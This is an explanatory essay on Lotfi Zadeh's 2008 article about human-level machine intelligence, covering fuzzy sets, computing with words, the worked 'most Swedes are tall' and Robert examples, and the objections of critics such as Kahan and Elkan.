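# Lotfi Zadeh's 2008 article "Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence: Is It Achievable?"

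## What the article claims and the ideas it relies on

"Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence: Is It Achievable? The Need for a Paradigm Shift" is an article by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, published in *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* in August 2008. Zadeh argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would not reach human level with its main tools, which were true-or-false logic and the probability theory built on it. People think and talk in loose terms such as "tall", "soon" and "heavy traffic", and Zadeh held that those tools could not handle such terms well. He proposed adding methods that compute with the words of ordinary language.

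Zadeh (1921–2017) was an electrical engineer and system theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. He founded the theory of fuzzy sets with a 1965 paper. That paper had almost 100,000 citations by 2017, according to *Fuzzy Logic Is Not Fuzzy* (Dzitac, Filip and Manolescu, 2017). In 1973 he introduced variables whose values are words instead of numbers, and almost all practical applications of fuzzy logic now use them.

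### Publication history

The article is one of several texts by Zadeh with nearly the same title. *Toward Human-Level Machine Intelligence* (2006) was a paper for an IEEE conference on AI tools in Washington that November. He reused the title in February 2008 for a plenary lecture to WSEAS, a conference organiser, and the lecture's abstract contains his plainest complaint against two-valued logic. The magazine article, *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* (2008), followed in August (volume 3, number 3, pages 11 to 22), and he gave a talk at Stanford University the same month. A later version appeared in *Acta Technica Jaurinensis* (2009, pages 135 to 158), a journal of Széchenyi István University in Győr, Hungary. The journal put that issue online only in September 2013, so some citations give that year.

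In an index record's abstract of the magazine article, Zadeh calls for "mechanization of these capabilities" without having named any. The abstract of the 2009 version of *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* includes the missing sentences, which contain the core of his argument, and a complaint about automated customer service. The magazine record lists "customer service" among its keywords, so the magazine probably had the fuller text too, and an indexer probably cut it. This account relies on these published abstracts and, for the steps they leave out, on Zadeh's papers and lectures from the same years.

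### Degrees of truth

In bivalent logic, every statement is either true or false, and a thing is either in a set or outside it. To use the word "young" in this logic, someone has to pick a cut-off age. If the cut-off is 30, Mary is young the day before her thirtieth birthday and not young the next day, which is not how people use the word.

A fuzzy set is a class without a sharp boundary, to which things belong to a degree between 0 and 1. The rule that assigns the degrees is its membership function, usually written μ. Suppose the membership function of "young" gives the age 25 a value of 0.8:

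μ_young(25) = 0.8

If the membership function for "young" gives 0.8 at age 25, then "Mary is young" is true to degree 0.8 when Mary is 25. The same function might give 1 at age 18 and 0 at age 60, with a smooth slope in between. An ordinary set is the special case in which the function takes only the values 0 and 1.

The 0.8 measures how well Mary's age fits the word, not a probability, since her age is known to be 25. Zadeh was thinking about this distinction before he had a theory of it. Zadeh (1999), in *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words*, quoted his own 1961 paper, which called for a mathematics of "fuzzy or cloudy quantities" that probability distributions cannot describe. The longest-running dispute about his ideas is whether probability can in fact describe them.

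"Fuzzy logic" has two meanings, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge the article. In the narrow sense, it is a branch of symbolic logic with degrees of truth, which logicians develop using syntax, semantics and axioms, as in classical logic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Fuzzy Logic*). In the broad sense, which Zadeh meant, it is a collection of methods for controlling machines, analysing vague language and similar tasks. He insisted that the methods themselves are exact, calling fuzzy logic "a precise logic of imprecision and approximate reasoning" in *Is there a need for fuzzy logic?* (2008). A reviewer of that paper on the mathematics portal MaRDI was less enthusiastic, and described Zadeh's system as "a bunch of partly heuristic methods" for turning vague verbal information into something a computer can use. That seems a fair description, and not necessarily a criticism,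 since engineers often use heuristic methods.

### Perceptions and granules

Zadeh's case against bivalent tools depends on a contrast between measurement-based information, which is expressed in measured numbers, and perception-based information, which is expressed in imprecise words. In *Granular Computing and Rough Set Theory*, slides for a Warsaw conference, Zadeh (2007) paired examples of the two. "It is 35 °C" is measurement-based, and its perception-based counterpart is "it is very warm". Similarly, "over 70% of Swedes are taller than 175 cm" is paired with "most Swedes are tall". Some perception-based statements on his list have no measurement-based counterpart, such as "traffic is heavy" and "it is hard to find parking near the campus". Zadeh treated measurements as a special case of perception-based information because he saw an exact value as the limiting case of an inexact one.

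Zadeh used the word "granule" for what an imprecise word picks out, a clump of values that people treat together because they are alike, near each other, hard to tell apart or useful for the same purpose. The ages called "young" form a granule, as do the unemployment rates called "high", which might include a measured rate of 7.3%. Granules can have sharp edges, as when a form asks for age in whole years, but those in ordinary speech mostly overlap, so a person of 38 may be somewhat young and somewhat middle-aged. In the 1999 paper, Zadeh compared grouping values this way to data compression. A person who remembers that a neck was long has discarded the exact length but kept what matters for most purposes.

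### The argument in steps

Zadeh wrote his argument as running prose. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Two human abilities stand out in importance. People can reason, converse and make rational decisions when their information is imprecise, uncertain, incomplete or only partly true. They can also carry out a wide variety of physical and mental tasks without any measurements or calculations.
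2. Human-level machine intelligence requires the mechanization of both abilities and, in particular, of the understanding of natural language.
3. AI's tools rest in large measure on bivalent logic and on the probability theory built on it.
4. Such tools cannot mechanize those abilities.
5. Significant progress toward human-level machine intelligence therefore needs a paradigm shift.

The choice of abilities in the first premise favors Zadeh's conclusion. In *Is there a need for fuzzy logic?*, from the same year, he named the same two abilities, in almost the same words, as the things that fuzzy logic tries to formalize. So he described what AI lacked in nearly the same terms as what his own theory offers. Someone who started from a different list, such as one that included learning from experience, which Zadeh's omits, would conclude that AI lacked a different tool.

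It is unclear what "mechanization" of the second ability could mean. Zadeh's usual examples are driving in city traffic and parking a car, which people do by eye. But a computer cannot do anything "without any computations". Zadeh's answer was to have the machine compute with sentences that describe perceptions. The Warsaw slides are explicit that the machine would work on what people say about their perceptions, never on the perceptions themselves. This explains why language is so prominent in the second premise. But a driver backing into a parking space does not first describe the space in sentences. A machine that parked well from camera images and distance readings would match human performance without using words, and it is hard to see why that should not count as mechanizing the ability.

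### From imprecise language to inadequate tools

Zadeh's argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. His claim that AI relied heavily on classical logic and probability is historical, and he hedged it with "in large measure". He needs an argument for the further claim that those tools *cannot* achieve human-level machine intelligence, because it is about what is possible.

Zadeh gave the fullest version of this argument in the Warsaw slides. He reasoned that a natural language is basically a system for describing perceptions. Perceptions are imprecise because the sense organs and the brain have a limited ability to resolve detail and store information, and this imprecision passes into the language that describes them. The reasoning to this point is plausible enough. He then stated that bivalent logic and the probability theory based on it lack "NL-capability", his term for the ability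 to compute with information in natural language. He called this a "key observation" but gave no derivation of it in the slides.

In the February 2008 lecture, Zadeh went a little further and blamed a "fundamental conflict" between the precision of bivalent logic and the imprecision of the real world, where most propositions, as people perceive them, are true to a degree. A logic that admits only true and false is "intolerant of imprecision and partial truth".

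But precise mathematics can describe vague things. A meteorologist can model a cloud, which has no sharp edge, with precise equations. Zadeh's own theory depends on this. A membership function is an ordinary mathematical function, and once someone has fixed the curve for "young", the statement that age 25 belongs to "young" to degree 0.8 is either true or false. Fuzzy logic therefore uses bivalent mathematics to describe vagueness successfully. Bivalent logic cannot take "Mary is young" as one of its own statements and leave it partly true. That limit is real, but it is much narrower than the claim that the two human abilities are "beyond the reach" of everything built on such logic.

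Zadeh sometimes gave a more defensible version of the premise. In the 1999 paper, he granted that classical logics and AI's existing language techniques also deal with sentences of natural language, but he claimed that his method offered "a much more expressive language" for representing knowledge and more versatile machinery for reasoning with it. Predicate logic, the standard formal logic, has symbols for "all" and "some" but none for "most" or "usually", and everyday reasoning often uses such words.

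*A New Frontier in Computation* (Zadeh, 2006), a keynote abstract for a conference in Bonn, illustrates the difficulty with a drive from Berkeley to Santa Barbara. It is about 10 am. The trip to Monterey will probably take about two hours, lunch there about an hour, and the rest of the way probably about five hours. What is the probability of arriving before about six pm? Adding the times gives exactly six o'clock, but the probability depends entirely on how much leeway "about" and "probably" allow, which the addition ignores. Zadeh concluded that existing methods of language processing could not deal with such problems.

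The example shows that someone must represent the slack somehow, but not that only fuzzy logic can do it. A statistician would use probability distributions over the driving times. Zadeh's Berkeley colleague William Kahan made the general form of this objection in 1975, when he said he knew of no problem "that could not be solved better by ordinary logic". Kahan's claim is as sweeping as Zadeh's and comes with as little proof. The article needed to settle whether bivalent tools are incapable of handling vague language or merely awkward at it. If they are only awkward, the new methods are worth having, but human-level machine intelligence does not require them.

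### An addition to AI's tools

The "paradigm shift" Zadeh wanted would add to AI's existing methods rather than replace them. In the abstract, he called for "an addition to the armamentarium of AI". He regarded bivalent logic as a part of fuzzy logic, so the old methods would survive as special cases. In *Is there a need for fuzzy logic?*, he said that any theory based on bivalent logic could be upgraded by adding fuzzy concepts to it, and gave fuzzy control and fuzzy probability theory as examples. He also expected measurements to remain in use. In *A New Direction in AI* (2001), he described the problems he cared about as ones in which the information relevant to a decision is a mixture of measurements and perceptions.

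The addition has two parts. The first, which Zadeh called "nontraditional", is computing with words, a method whose inputs and outputs are words and sentences of ordinary language. He also gave it the more general name NL-Computation. The Santa Barbara trip is an example of such a problem, since the information is given in words and the answer can be too. The central part of the method is precisiation, Zadeh's term for translating a vague sentence such as "most Swedes are tall" into a mathematically defined one.

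The second part is a "progression from computing with numbers to computing with words", which Zadeh called "countertraditional". He meant the tradition of the sciences, which *Computing with Words and Perceptions (CWP)* describes as a deep-seated habit of trying to move from perceptions to measurements and from words to numbers. To illustrate it, he liked to quote Lord Kelvin, who said in 1883 that knowledge one cannot express in numbers is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Zadeh thought this attitude explained much of the hostility to his word-valued variables when he first presented them in 1972. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked then whether he was offering important ideas or "indulging in wishful thinking".

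Zadeh saw a reason to replace numbers with words even when the numbers are available: rules stated in words can be easier to write and run than an exact formula. The Warsaw slides give the example of a Honda automatic transmission. Its designers could measure speed, but they sorted it into overlapping granules such as "low" and "high" so that a handful of rules would be enough. One rule lowers the gear setting by three if the speed is low and the shift is high. Zadeh called giving up unneeded precision in this way the fuzzy logic gambit, after the chess player's sacrifice of a piece for a better position.

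The two parts of the addition seem to match two reasons Zadeh gives in the same slides for using granules. Either nobody knows the exact value and it can only be described in words, or the exact value is available but nobody needs it. Granules have a better record in engineering when used for the second reason, as the transmission illustrates. But the first reason is the one that bears on human-level intelligence, because a machine that talks with people has to work with the words they use.

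In the February lecture, Zadeh also predicted a growing role for soft computing, his name for the combined use of fuzzy logic, neural networks, evolutionary and probabilistic computing, and machine learning. He thought these methods generally work better together than separately. This makes the article harder to judge, because the methods he favoured included neural networks and machine learning, while the two additions in the abstract are specifically about computing with words. A neural network that handled vague language well, without anyone translating the sentences into mathematical form, would be a success for soft computing but would count against the claim that precisiation belongs at the centre.

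Zadeh gave a guarded answer to the question in his title. He called human-level machine intelligence "a challenge that is hard to meet", but did not call it impossible in the abstract. He wrote that his additions would be "an important step" toward achieving it and applying it in fields such as decision-making, diagnosis and the assessment of causality, though he did not promise that they would be enough to achieve it.

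## "Most Swedes are tall": computing an answer from a vague sentence

For years Zadeh used one small problem to show how computing with words should work: given only that most Swedes are tall, what is their average height? The premise contains no numbers, so ordinary arithmetic can't be applied to it directly, but an average of 185 cm clearly fits it well and an average of 155 cm does not.

In the Bonn keynote, Zadeh divided NL-Computation into three modules. The precisiation module translates the sentence and the question into mathematical expressions. The protoform module reduces those expressions to a general pattern. The computation module then deduces an answer and turns it back into words.

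### Translating the sentence

Zadeh's translations all have the same form, which he called a generalized constraint:

X isr R

In "X isr R", X is the variable the sentence is about, R restricts its values, and the index r indicates how. Zadeh pronounced "isr" as "ezar". The form is based on the idea that learning something about a quantity means learning some limit on its values.

When r is blank, the constraint concerns possibility. "Monika is young" becomes "Age(Monika) is young", and the membership function of "young" serves as a possibility distribution, which gives each age its degree of compatibility with the sentence. The ages 18, 19 and 20 can all have possibility 1, but they could not all have probability 1, because the probabilities of all ages must sum to 1.

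Other indices change what the numbers in R mean. In the Warsaw slides, Zadeh translated "Robert is half German, quarter French and quarter Italian" as

Ethnicity(Robert) isv (0.5|German + 0.25|French + 0.25|Italian)

The v stands for "veristic": the numbers are degrees of truth, so "Robert is French" is a quarter true. With "isp", where p stands for probability, the same numbers would mean that Robert has a single, unknown ethnicity and a one in four chance of being French. Zadeh counted ordinary probability distributions and true-or-false restrictions, such as "X lies between 2 and 5", as special cases of the form.

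In the sentence about Swedes, the restricted variable is a fraction:

Count(tall.Swedes/Swedes) is most

Because people are tall to a degree, Zadeh counted them by degree, so that a Swede who is tall to degree 0.6 adds 0.6 to the total. To spell this out he introduced an unknown function, the height density, and reused the letter X for it. X(h)dh is the fraction of Swedes whose height lies between h and h + dh. Everyone's height lies somewhere between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, so the fractions add up to the whole population:

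∫ₐᵇ X(h) dh = 1

Multiplying the density by μ_tall(h), the degree to which a height h counts as tall, and adding up over all heights gives the fraction of Swedes who are tall. The sentence restricts that fraction:

∫ₐᵇ X(h) μ_tall(h) dh is most

A second membership function, μ_most, gives the degree to which a fraction counts as "most". Each conceivable height density therefore has a possibility:

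π(X) = μ_most( ∫ₐᵇ X(h) μ_tall(h) dh )

"Most Swedes are tall" thus translates into a grade for each possible distribution of Swedish heights, without identifying any one distribution as the true one.

### Deducing the average

The next step is to identify the sentence's pattern, or protoform, which is "Q A's are B's". "Few professors are rich" has the same pattern, so the same rules of deduction apply to both sentences. One of Zadeh's rules of this kind is a syllogism. If Q1 A's are B's, and Q2 of the things that are both A and B are C's, then Q1 × Q2 of the A's are both B and C. For example, if most people who overeat become obese, and most people who overeat and are obese have high blood pressure, then "most times most" of those who overeat have both conditions. Suppose "most" starts to apply at a proportion of 0.5 and is fully true from 0.8. Then "most times most" starts to apply at 0.25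 and is fully true from 0.64, so chaining "most" statements quickly weakens the conclusion.

The question about the average height also needs a translation. The average is the sum of all heights, each weighted by the fraction of people who have it, and Zadeh wrote the unknown answer as ?Q:

∫ₐᵇ h X(h) dh is ?Q

The main rule of deduction, the extension principle, carries a restriction on one quantity over to another quantity that depends on the same unknowns. If the information is "f(X) is A" and the question concerns g(X), the answer is a fuzzy set B with the membership function

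μ_B(v) = sup_u μ_A(f(u)), subject to v = g(u)

Here u stands for a possible value of the unknown X, v for a candidate answer, and "sup" for the highest value that the expression can reach or approach. In the Swedes problem, the unknown is the whole height density, f gives the fraction who are tall, and g gives the average:

μ_average(v) = sup_X μ_most( ∫ₐᵇ X(h) μ_tall(h) dh ), subject to v = ∫ₐᵇ h X(h) dh

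To grade an average height of 180 cm, for example, one considers every distribution of heights with that average and grades how well each fits "most Swedes are tall". The highest of those grades becomes the grade for 180 cm.

Zadeh stopped at the formula, both in the slides and in his 1999 paper, so the following numbers are an illustration and not his. Suppose that "tall" rises evenly from 0 at 160 cm to 1 at 190 cm, that "most" rises evenly from 0 at a fraction of 0.5 to 1 at a fraction of 0.8, and that all heights lie between 160 and 190 cm. A person of height h is then tall to degree (h − 160)/30. If T is the fraction of Swedes who are tall, counted by degree, the average height is

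average = 160 + 30T

Each average goes with exactly one value of T, so there is nothing to search for.

| Average height | Fraction tall (T) | Possibility |
|---|---|---|
| 175 cm or less | 0.50 or less | 0 |
| 178 cm | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 180 cm | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 182 cm | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 184 cm or more | 0.80 or more | 1 |

The answer is a fuzzy set, which one might put back into words as "at least about 180 cm". This is a meaningful answer to a question that seemed to contain nothing to calculate with.

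### How much comes from outside the sentence

The upper end of the answer comes from the assumed range of heights, not from the sentence "most Swedes are tall". If heights can go up to 205 cm and "tall" stays at 1 above 190 cm, a country where everyone is 205 cm tall fits the sentence perfectly. An average of 205 cm is then fully possible, as is every average from 184 cm up. Reading "most" as "most but not all" would lower the upper end only slightly. If "most" excluded every fraction above 0.9, a country with nine tenths of its people at 205 cm and the rest at 160 cm would still fit, with an average of 200.5 cm.

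The lower end also moves if heights can go down to 140 cm. A population with four fifths of its people at 190 cm and one fifth at 140 cm has an average of 180 cm and a T of 0.8, so the possibility of a 180 cm average rises from 0.56 to 1.

Nobody believes such a country exists, but the extension principle grades an average by its best-fitting distribution, however strange. The sentence carries very little information, and any method would need more to return a narrow range. Zadeh allowed for this. In another of his examples, the question is how much older Vera is than Pat. Vera has a son in his late twenties and a daughter in her late thirties, while Pat has a daughter close to thirty and has practised dermatology for close to 20 years. Zadeh added two facts of world knowledge: women bear children from about 16 to about 42, and doctors start practising between about 20 and about 40. If "late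 twenties" means 27 to 29, "late thirties" means 37 to 39 and the other figures are exact, Vera is between 53 and 71 and Pat is between 46 and 60. Vera could therefore be anywhere from 7 years younger than Pat to 25 years older. Almost all of the difficulty is in knowing which two facts to add, and the formulas do not help with that.

Someone also has to supply the membership functions. Kreinovich, in *Zadeh's Vision of Going from Fuzzy to Computing With Words*, described two common methods. One is to poll experts and use the fraction who call a value "small". The other is to ask one expert to mark a degree on a scale from 0 to 5 and turn a 3 into 3/5. Different experts give different degrees, and a single expert usually cannot tell 81 from 82 on a scale of 100. The choice of function affects the answer. For example, if "most" became fully true only at 0.9, averages would become fully possible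 at 187 cm instead of 184. Some researchers therefore replace each degree with an interval, such as 0.8 to 0.85, or even with a fuzzy set of degrees. This represents what experts know more faithfully, but Kreinovich complained that each repair makes the mathematics more complex.

The computation can be hard as well. The example above was easy only because tallness rose in a straight line over the whole range. In the 1999 paper, Zadeh conceded that applying the extension principle generally means solving a nonlinear program, a type of optimization problem that can take a lot of computation. He wanted approximate methods that would exploit the vagueness of the question, which he said "we need—and do not have at present." Without them, he wrote, the effort of finding a solution might be out of proportion to the imprecision of the words. In 2004, he still described the translation language as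 being at an early stage.

Later researchers got further with his test problems. In *Advances in linguistic data-oriented uncertainty modeling, reasoning, and intelligent decision making*, a 2015 dissertation at the University of Southern California, Rajati built models for 24 quantifier words and recast the Swedes problem as a weighted average. Rajati also solved the optimization approximately for a similar problem about a man named John, in one version considering only bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. That kind of restriction would rule out the country of giants and dwarfs, but it too is an assumption that the sentence doesn't supply.

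### Precise meaning and intended meaning

Zadeh could call a method precise even if its output was "at least about 180 cm", because he distinguished two senses of "precise". A statement has precision of value (v-precision) if it gives an exact value, and precision of meaning (m-precision) if its meaning is exactly defined. "X lies between 2 and 5" does not fix the value of X, but its meaning is exact. Precisiation likewise gives "most Swedes are tall" an exact mathematical meaning while leaving it imprecise about heights.

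But an exact meaning can be the wrong one. Zadeh pointed out in the Bonn keynote that one sentence may have many precise versions. "More than half of all Swedes are over 180 cm" is an exact but rather poor translation of "most Swedes are tall", because it brings back the sharp cut-off. He therefore required a good translation to have high cointension, his word for closeness in meaning between the precise version and the original. He treated closeness as qualitative and gave no procedure for measuring it, so people still have to judge whether a translation captures the sentence.

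Zadeh's own translations do not always pass this test, as the count by degree shows. If every Swede is exactly 184 cm tall, each is tall to degree 0.8 in the illustration, so T is 0.8 and "most Swedes are tall" is fully true. The result is the same if four fifths are 190 cm and the rest 160 cm. People ordinarily mean the second kind of population when they use the sentence. In the first, nobody is fully tall, and "Swedes are fairly tall" would be the natural description.

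The syllogism about overeating has a worse problem. Zadeh translated "overeating causes obesity" as "most of those who overeat become obese", which omits the causal claim. The translation would be just as true if some third factor made people both overeat and gain weight. Zadeh also acknowledged smaller simplifications. His standard treatment of "very" squares the degree of membership, so someone tall to degree 0.8 is very tall to degree 0.64. In the 1999 paper, he called this a convention and said it should not be mistaken for a realistic account of the word.

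Zadeh also accepted that some concepts cannot be translated at all. In a 2002 workshop paper, *In Quest of Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems*, he called such concepts "amorphic" and gave causality as the main example, because for any definition of it, someone can construct cases where the definition fails or gives counterintuitive results. He thought such a concept could be defined only for a restricted range of cases. This fits poorly with the 2008 article, which lists the assessment of causality among the fields that would benefit from his approach. In the 2002 paper he also declared his translation language "maximally expressive" by construction and inferred that whatever it cannot define is in effect undefinable. This does not follow, because he left the list of constraint types open, and always being able to add another type does not show that every definable concept will eventually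 fit.

The theory also doesn't explain how a machine would perform the translation step, which is its most serious gap because it aimed to mechanize the understanding of natural language. Zadeh described the system as a dictionary that pairs sentences with their precise versions. The sample in the Warsaw slides has one entry, "Lily is young", followed by rows of dots. People keep saying new things, so a dictionary of sentences needs a general way to produce entries for unlisted ones. In the Swedes problem Zadeh did the translation himself, so a person had already understood the sentence before the computation began.

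Kreinovich described the shortfall differently. Existing systems turn words into numbers, process the numbers, and turn the result back into words. On Kreinovich's reading, Zadeh wanted to "cut the middleman" and process words directly, so that one could add "small" and "medium" and get a word. Kreinovich concluded that "we are still far from this vision". Zadeh probably did not want to eliminate the numbers, since he insisted that his method has a mathematical foundation, and the Swedes calculation uses numbers throughout.

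### The rules that industry adopted

Industry took up a much simpler tool, the fuzzy if-then rule. It has the form "if X is A and Y is B then Z is C", where A, B and C are words with membership functions. A few such rules can summarize a whole function. Three are enough to describe a curve that rises and then falls, with Y small when X is small, large when X is medium, and small again when X is large. Zadeh acknowledged in the 1999 paper that practical applications mostly used a basic technique for interpolating between such rules, a special case of his general method.

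The Honda automatic transmission in the Warsaw slides needs six rules, each of which ends in a number for the change of gear setting:

- If speed is low and shift is high, −3.
- If speed is high and shift is low, +3.
- If throttle is low and speed is high, +3.
- If throttle is low and speed is low, +1.
- If throttle is high and speed is high, −1.
- If throttle is high and speed is low, −3.

Suppose the throttle is fully "low", the speed is "high" to degree 0.6 and "low" to degree 0.4, and the gear is in a middle position that counts as neither high nor low. These degrees are again illustrative. Only the third and fourth rules apply, to degrees 0.6 and 0.4. A common way to combine them is a weighted average, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2. As the car speeds up, the third rule gains weight and the output moves smoothly toward +3, without the jump that a sharp cutoff between low and high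 speed would cause.

By 2007 Zadeh could list uses of such rules in digital photography, consumer electronics, industrial control, biomedical instruments and patent classification. He also counted 51,096 papers with "fuzzy" in the title in INSPEC, an engineering database, compared with 569 for the whole of the 1970s. Title counts measure research activity better than practical use, but the growth is still substantial.

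This success supports the 2008 argument less than it might seem to, because the transmission doesn't have to interpret sentences. Its inputs are measurements, its output is a number, and an engineer wrote the rules in a fixed form. "Low speed" in the rules also doesn't have to match what drivers mean by the phrase. If the car changes gear badly, the engineer can adjust the curve for "low" until it changes gear well.

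The Swedes problem has no such test. Measuring Swedes would show whether most of them are tall, but not whether the formula had captured what "most Swedes are tall" means.

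## "Usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm": the dispute over probability and the article's reception

Zadeh's second test problem is to find the probability that Robert is home at about 6:15, given that he usually returns from work at about 6 pm. Anyone could check an answer by recording when Robert gets home. In *From Search Engines to Question Answering Systems*, Zadeh wrote that neither bivalent logic nor probability theory offers "effective tools for dealing with problems of this type". The premise is uncertain because of "usually" and imprecise because of "about".

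He posted a version of the problem to a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in AI, under the heading *The Robert Example (corrected)*. In this version, someone wants to telephone Robert at home at 6:30 and must choose between two kinds of operator call. A person-to-person call costs money only if Robert comes to the phone, while a station-to-station call is cheaper but costs money whoever answers. The choice depends on the probability that Robert is home.

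### Three answers

The numbers below are illustrative, not Zadeh's. They are based on his assumption that Robert stays home once he is back, but they treat 6:15 as an exact time, which he did not.

The first answer uses only probability theory. If the sentence means "with probability 0.8, Robert arrives within 15 minutes of 6:00", then the probability that he is home at 6:15 is between 0.8 and 1. It is 0.8 if the remaining 0.2 of the probability lies entirely after 6:15, and 1 if it lies entirely before 5:45.

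A statistician who wants a single number can assume a shape for the distribution. If arrival times follow a normal distribution centred on 6:00, half of the remaining 0.2 falls on each side, and the answer is 0.90. Any distribution symmetric about 6:00 would give the same result. The extra precision comes from the statistician's assumption, because the sentence gives no information about whether Robert is late as often as he is early.

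Zadeh's method keeps both words vague. Let "about 6" fall evenly from 1 at 6:00 to 0 half an hour either side, and let "usually" rise evenly from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at 0.8. His rule for such problems, a case of the extension principle used for the Swedes, grades each candidate probability p:

μ_answer(p) = sup_g μ_usually( ∫ μ_about 6(t) g(t) dt ), subject to p = the probability under g of arriving by 6:15

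Here g is any probability distribution of arrival times. For a given p, the distribution that best fits the sentence puts p of the arrivals at exactly 6:00, where they count fully as "about 6", and the rest just after 6:15, where they count half. The integral is then p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p. Putting that into the curve for "usually" gives a possibility of p/0.6 up to p = 0.6, and 1, or fully possible, above it. For example, a probability of 0.3 is possible to degree 0.5.

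This answer is much weaker than the other two. Its advantage appears when the meaning of "about" shifts a little, for example if the window in the first two answers is 20 minutes instead of 15 and Zadeh's half hour becomes 40 minutes.

| Method | Answer | Answer with the wider "about 6" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability bounds | 0.8 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Normal distribution | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Zadeh's rule | Fully possible from 0.6 up, falling to 0 at p = 0 | Fully possible from 0.47 up, falling to 0.42 at p = 0 |

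A five-minute difference in how someone reads "about" makes the bounds uninformative, because Robert might now arrive at 6:18 every time he is "on time". Zadeh's answer only becomes less precise, which is a point in favour of graded boundaries. The normal distribution also handles the change well, but using it requires assuming that Robert's arrival times are normally distributed.

Zadeh's actual question, with "about 6:15", gives a different result. If "by about 6:15" holds fully until 6:15 and fades to 0 at 6:45, a man who arrives at 6:16 counts as home to almost the full degree. The late arrivals that made low probabilities possible therefore no longer lower the probability much. Under the same rule, the possibility of a probability p is 0 up to p = 0.5 and rises to 1 at p = 0.8, exactly the curve for "usually". The method's answer is that Robert is usually home at about 6:15, which is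 also what most people would say without it.

For the telephone call, suppose person-to-person costs twice as much as station-to-station, someone else always answers when Robert is out, and only the cost of this one call matters. Station-to-station is then cheaper if the probability that he is home exceeds 0.5. For a call at 6:15, either of the first two answers is enough to show which type is cheaper. Zadeh's answer for "about 6:15" is also enough, but his answer for exactly 6:15 is not, because a probability of 0.4 is still possible to degree 0.67.

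Probability theory can handle the sentence once someone has decided what "usually" and "about" mean, and Zadeh's method needs such decisions too. The g in his rule is an ordinary probability distribution, and he added a way to grade how well these distributions fit vague words. This supports his call for an addition to existing tools better than it supports his claim that the old tools fail.

### "Wishful thinking" and refutation

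The wider dispute is much older than the 2008 article. When Kalman raised his question about wishful thinking in 1972, he also linked enthusiasm for fuzziness to a permissive climate in the United States, and said that it tended to produce "socially appealing slogans unaccompanied by the discipline of hard scientific work". In 1975, Kahan called fuzzy theory "wrong, wrong, and pernicious" and feared that it would encourage the imprecise thinking that had already caused so much trouble.

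These are complaints about attitude more than arguments, though Kalman's had some force in 1972, before there were applications. Zadeh answered at the end of his Warsaw slides that his critics had missed the fuzzy logic gambit, which gives up precision to reduce cost. That answer works well for Honda's engineers, who had exact measurements to give up, but less well for Robert's caller, who has none.

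Kahan made a sharper objection in March 1994, when he spoke for three minutes after a lecture by Zadeh in Phoenix. According to *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic* in Dr. Dobb's, Kahan said that a scientific idea contains "the germ of a refutation" and that fuzzy logic contains no claim anyone could refute.

The Robert problem shows what he could have meant. Suppose the notebook records that Robert was home at 6:15 on 65 evenings out of 100. That is strong evidence against 0.90 and against the bounds of 0.8 to 1, but it is consistent with Zadeh's answer for exactly 6:15, which gives some possibility to every probability except 0. This is partly to Zadeh's credit, since a vague sentence supports only a vague conclusion. But if the records did disagree with his answer, a defender could redraw the curve for "usually" and keep the theory.

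In the interview that followed the lecture, Zadeh said that classical logic is prescriptive, telling people how they should reason, while fuzzy logic is descriptive. He compared fuzzy logic to translation, where the translator takes no responsibility for what the text says. He was talking about one use of fuzzy logic, in which an engineer writes down a human solution as rules. The distinction works as a reply for that use, but as a defence of the whole theory it raises the question of whether fuzzy logic describes human reasoning accurately. Someone could test this by asking a hundred people how likely Robert is to be home and comparing their answers with the formula.

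Zadeh also rejected the idea that a method that succeeds in one field will succeed in another. He said that classical mathematics computes the orbits of planets very well, and that people wrongly infer it will do equally well with economies, whose parts and relationships are not well defined. This is a fair warning against Kahan's claim that ordinary logic solves every problem better, but it doesn't show that fuzzy methods do well with economies.

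### How degrees combine

A more technical objection concerns "and", "or" and "not". According to the encyclopedia entry *Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1996), most fuzzy logics take the degree of "A and B" to be the smaller of the two degrees, the degree of "A or B" to be the larger, and the degree of "not A" to be 1 minus the degree of A.

Suppose Ann and Bob are exactly the same height, and each is tall to degree 0.5. "Ann is tall and Bob is tall" gets 0.5, which seems right. "Ann is tall and Bob is not tall" also gets 0.5, although it should be plainly false because their heights are equal. The philosopher Kit Fine made this kind of objection in 1975, using the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. Changing the rule for "and" does not help, because both sentences join two statements of degree 0.5, and any rule that depends only on the degrees must give them the same value.

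Defenders of degrees can point out that ordinary speakers tolerate contradiction more than logicians do. In experiments published in 2011, Sam Alxatib and Jeffry Pelletier found that many people accept "he is tall and not tall" as a description of a man of middling height. This is decent evidence for giving such a sentence a middling degree. It doesn't help with the case of Ann and Bob, which is odd because equal heights are treated differently, and the degrees don't show that the heights are equal.

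Elkan applied the same reasoning to uncertainty. The probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related as well as on their separate probabilities, so he concluded that the rules of fuzzy logic cannot be used to reason about probability. He was right, but Zadeh did not use them that way in the Robert example. Zadeh calculated probabilities from a distribution over exact arrival times, which preserves the relations between events, and used degrees only to rate how well each distribution fits the words.

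Elkan's best-known attack was "The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic", published in *IEEE Expert* in August 1994. It added to the three rules a requirement that statements equivalent in classical logic have the same degree. For example, "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" are classically equivalent, but if A has degree 0.4 and B has 0.5, the rules give 0.6 to the first and 0.5 to the second. Elkan proved that under this requirement a system can contain at most two different degrees, which makes it two-valued in effect.

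The standard reply is that fuzzy logic was never meant to keep every classical equivalence. In particular, it gives up the law that "A or not A" is always fully true. This answers the theorem, which refutes a combination of rules that most fuzzy logicians do not accept, but someone must still explain which equivalences survive and why. Elkan noted in the 1996 entry that fuzzy logicians had not agreed on what the degrees mean apart from the rules for calculating with them.

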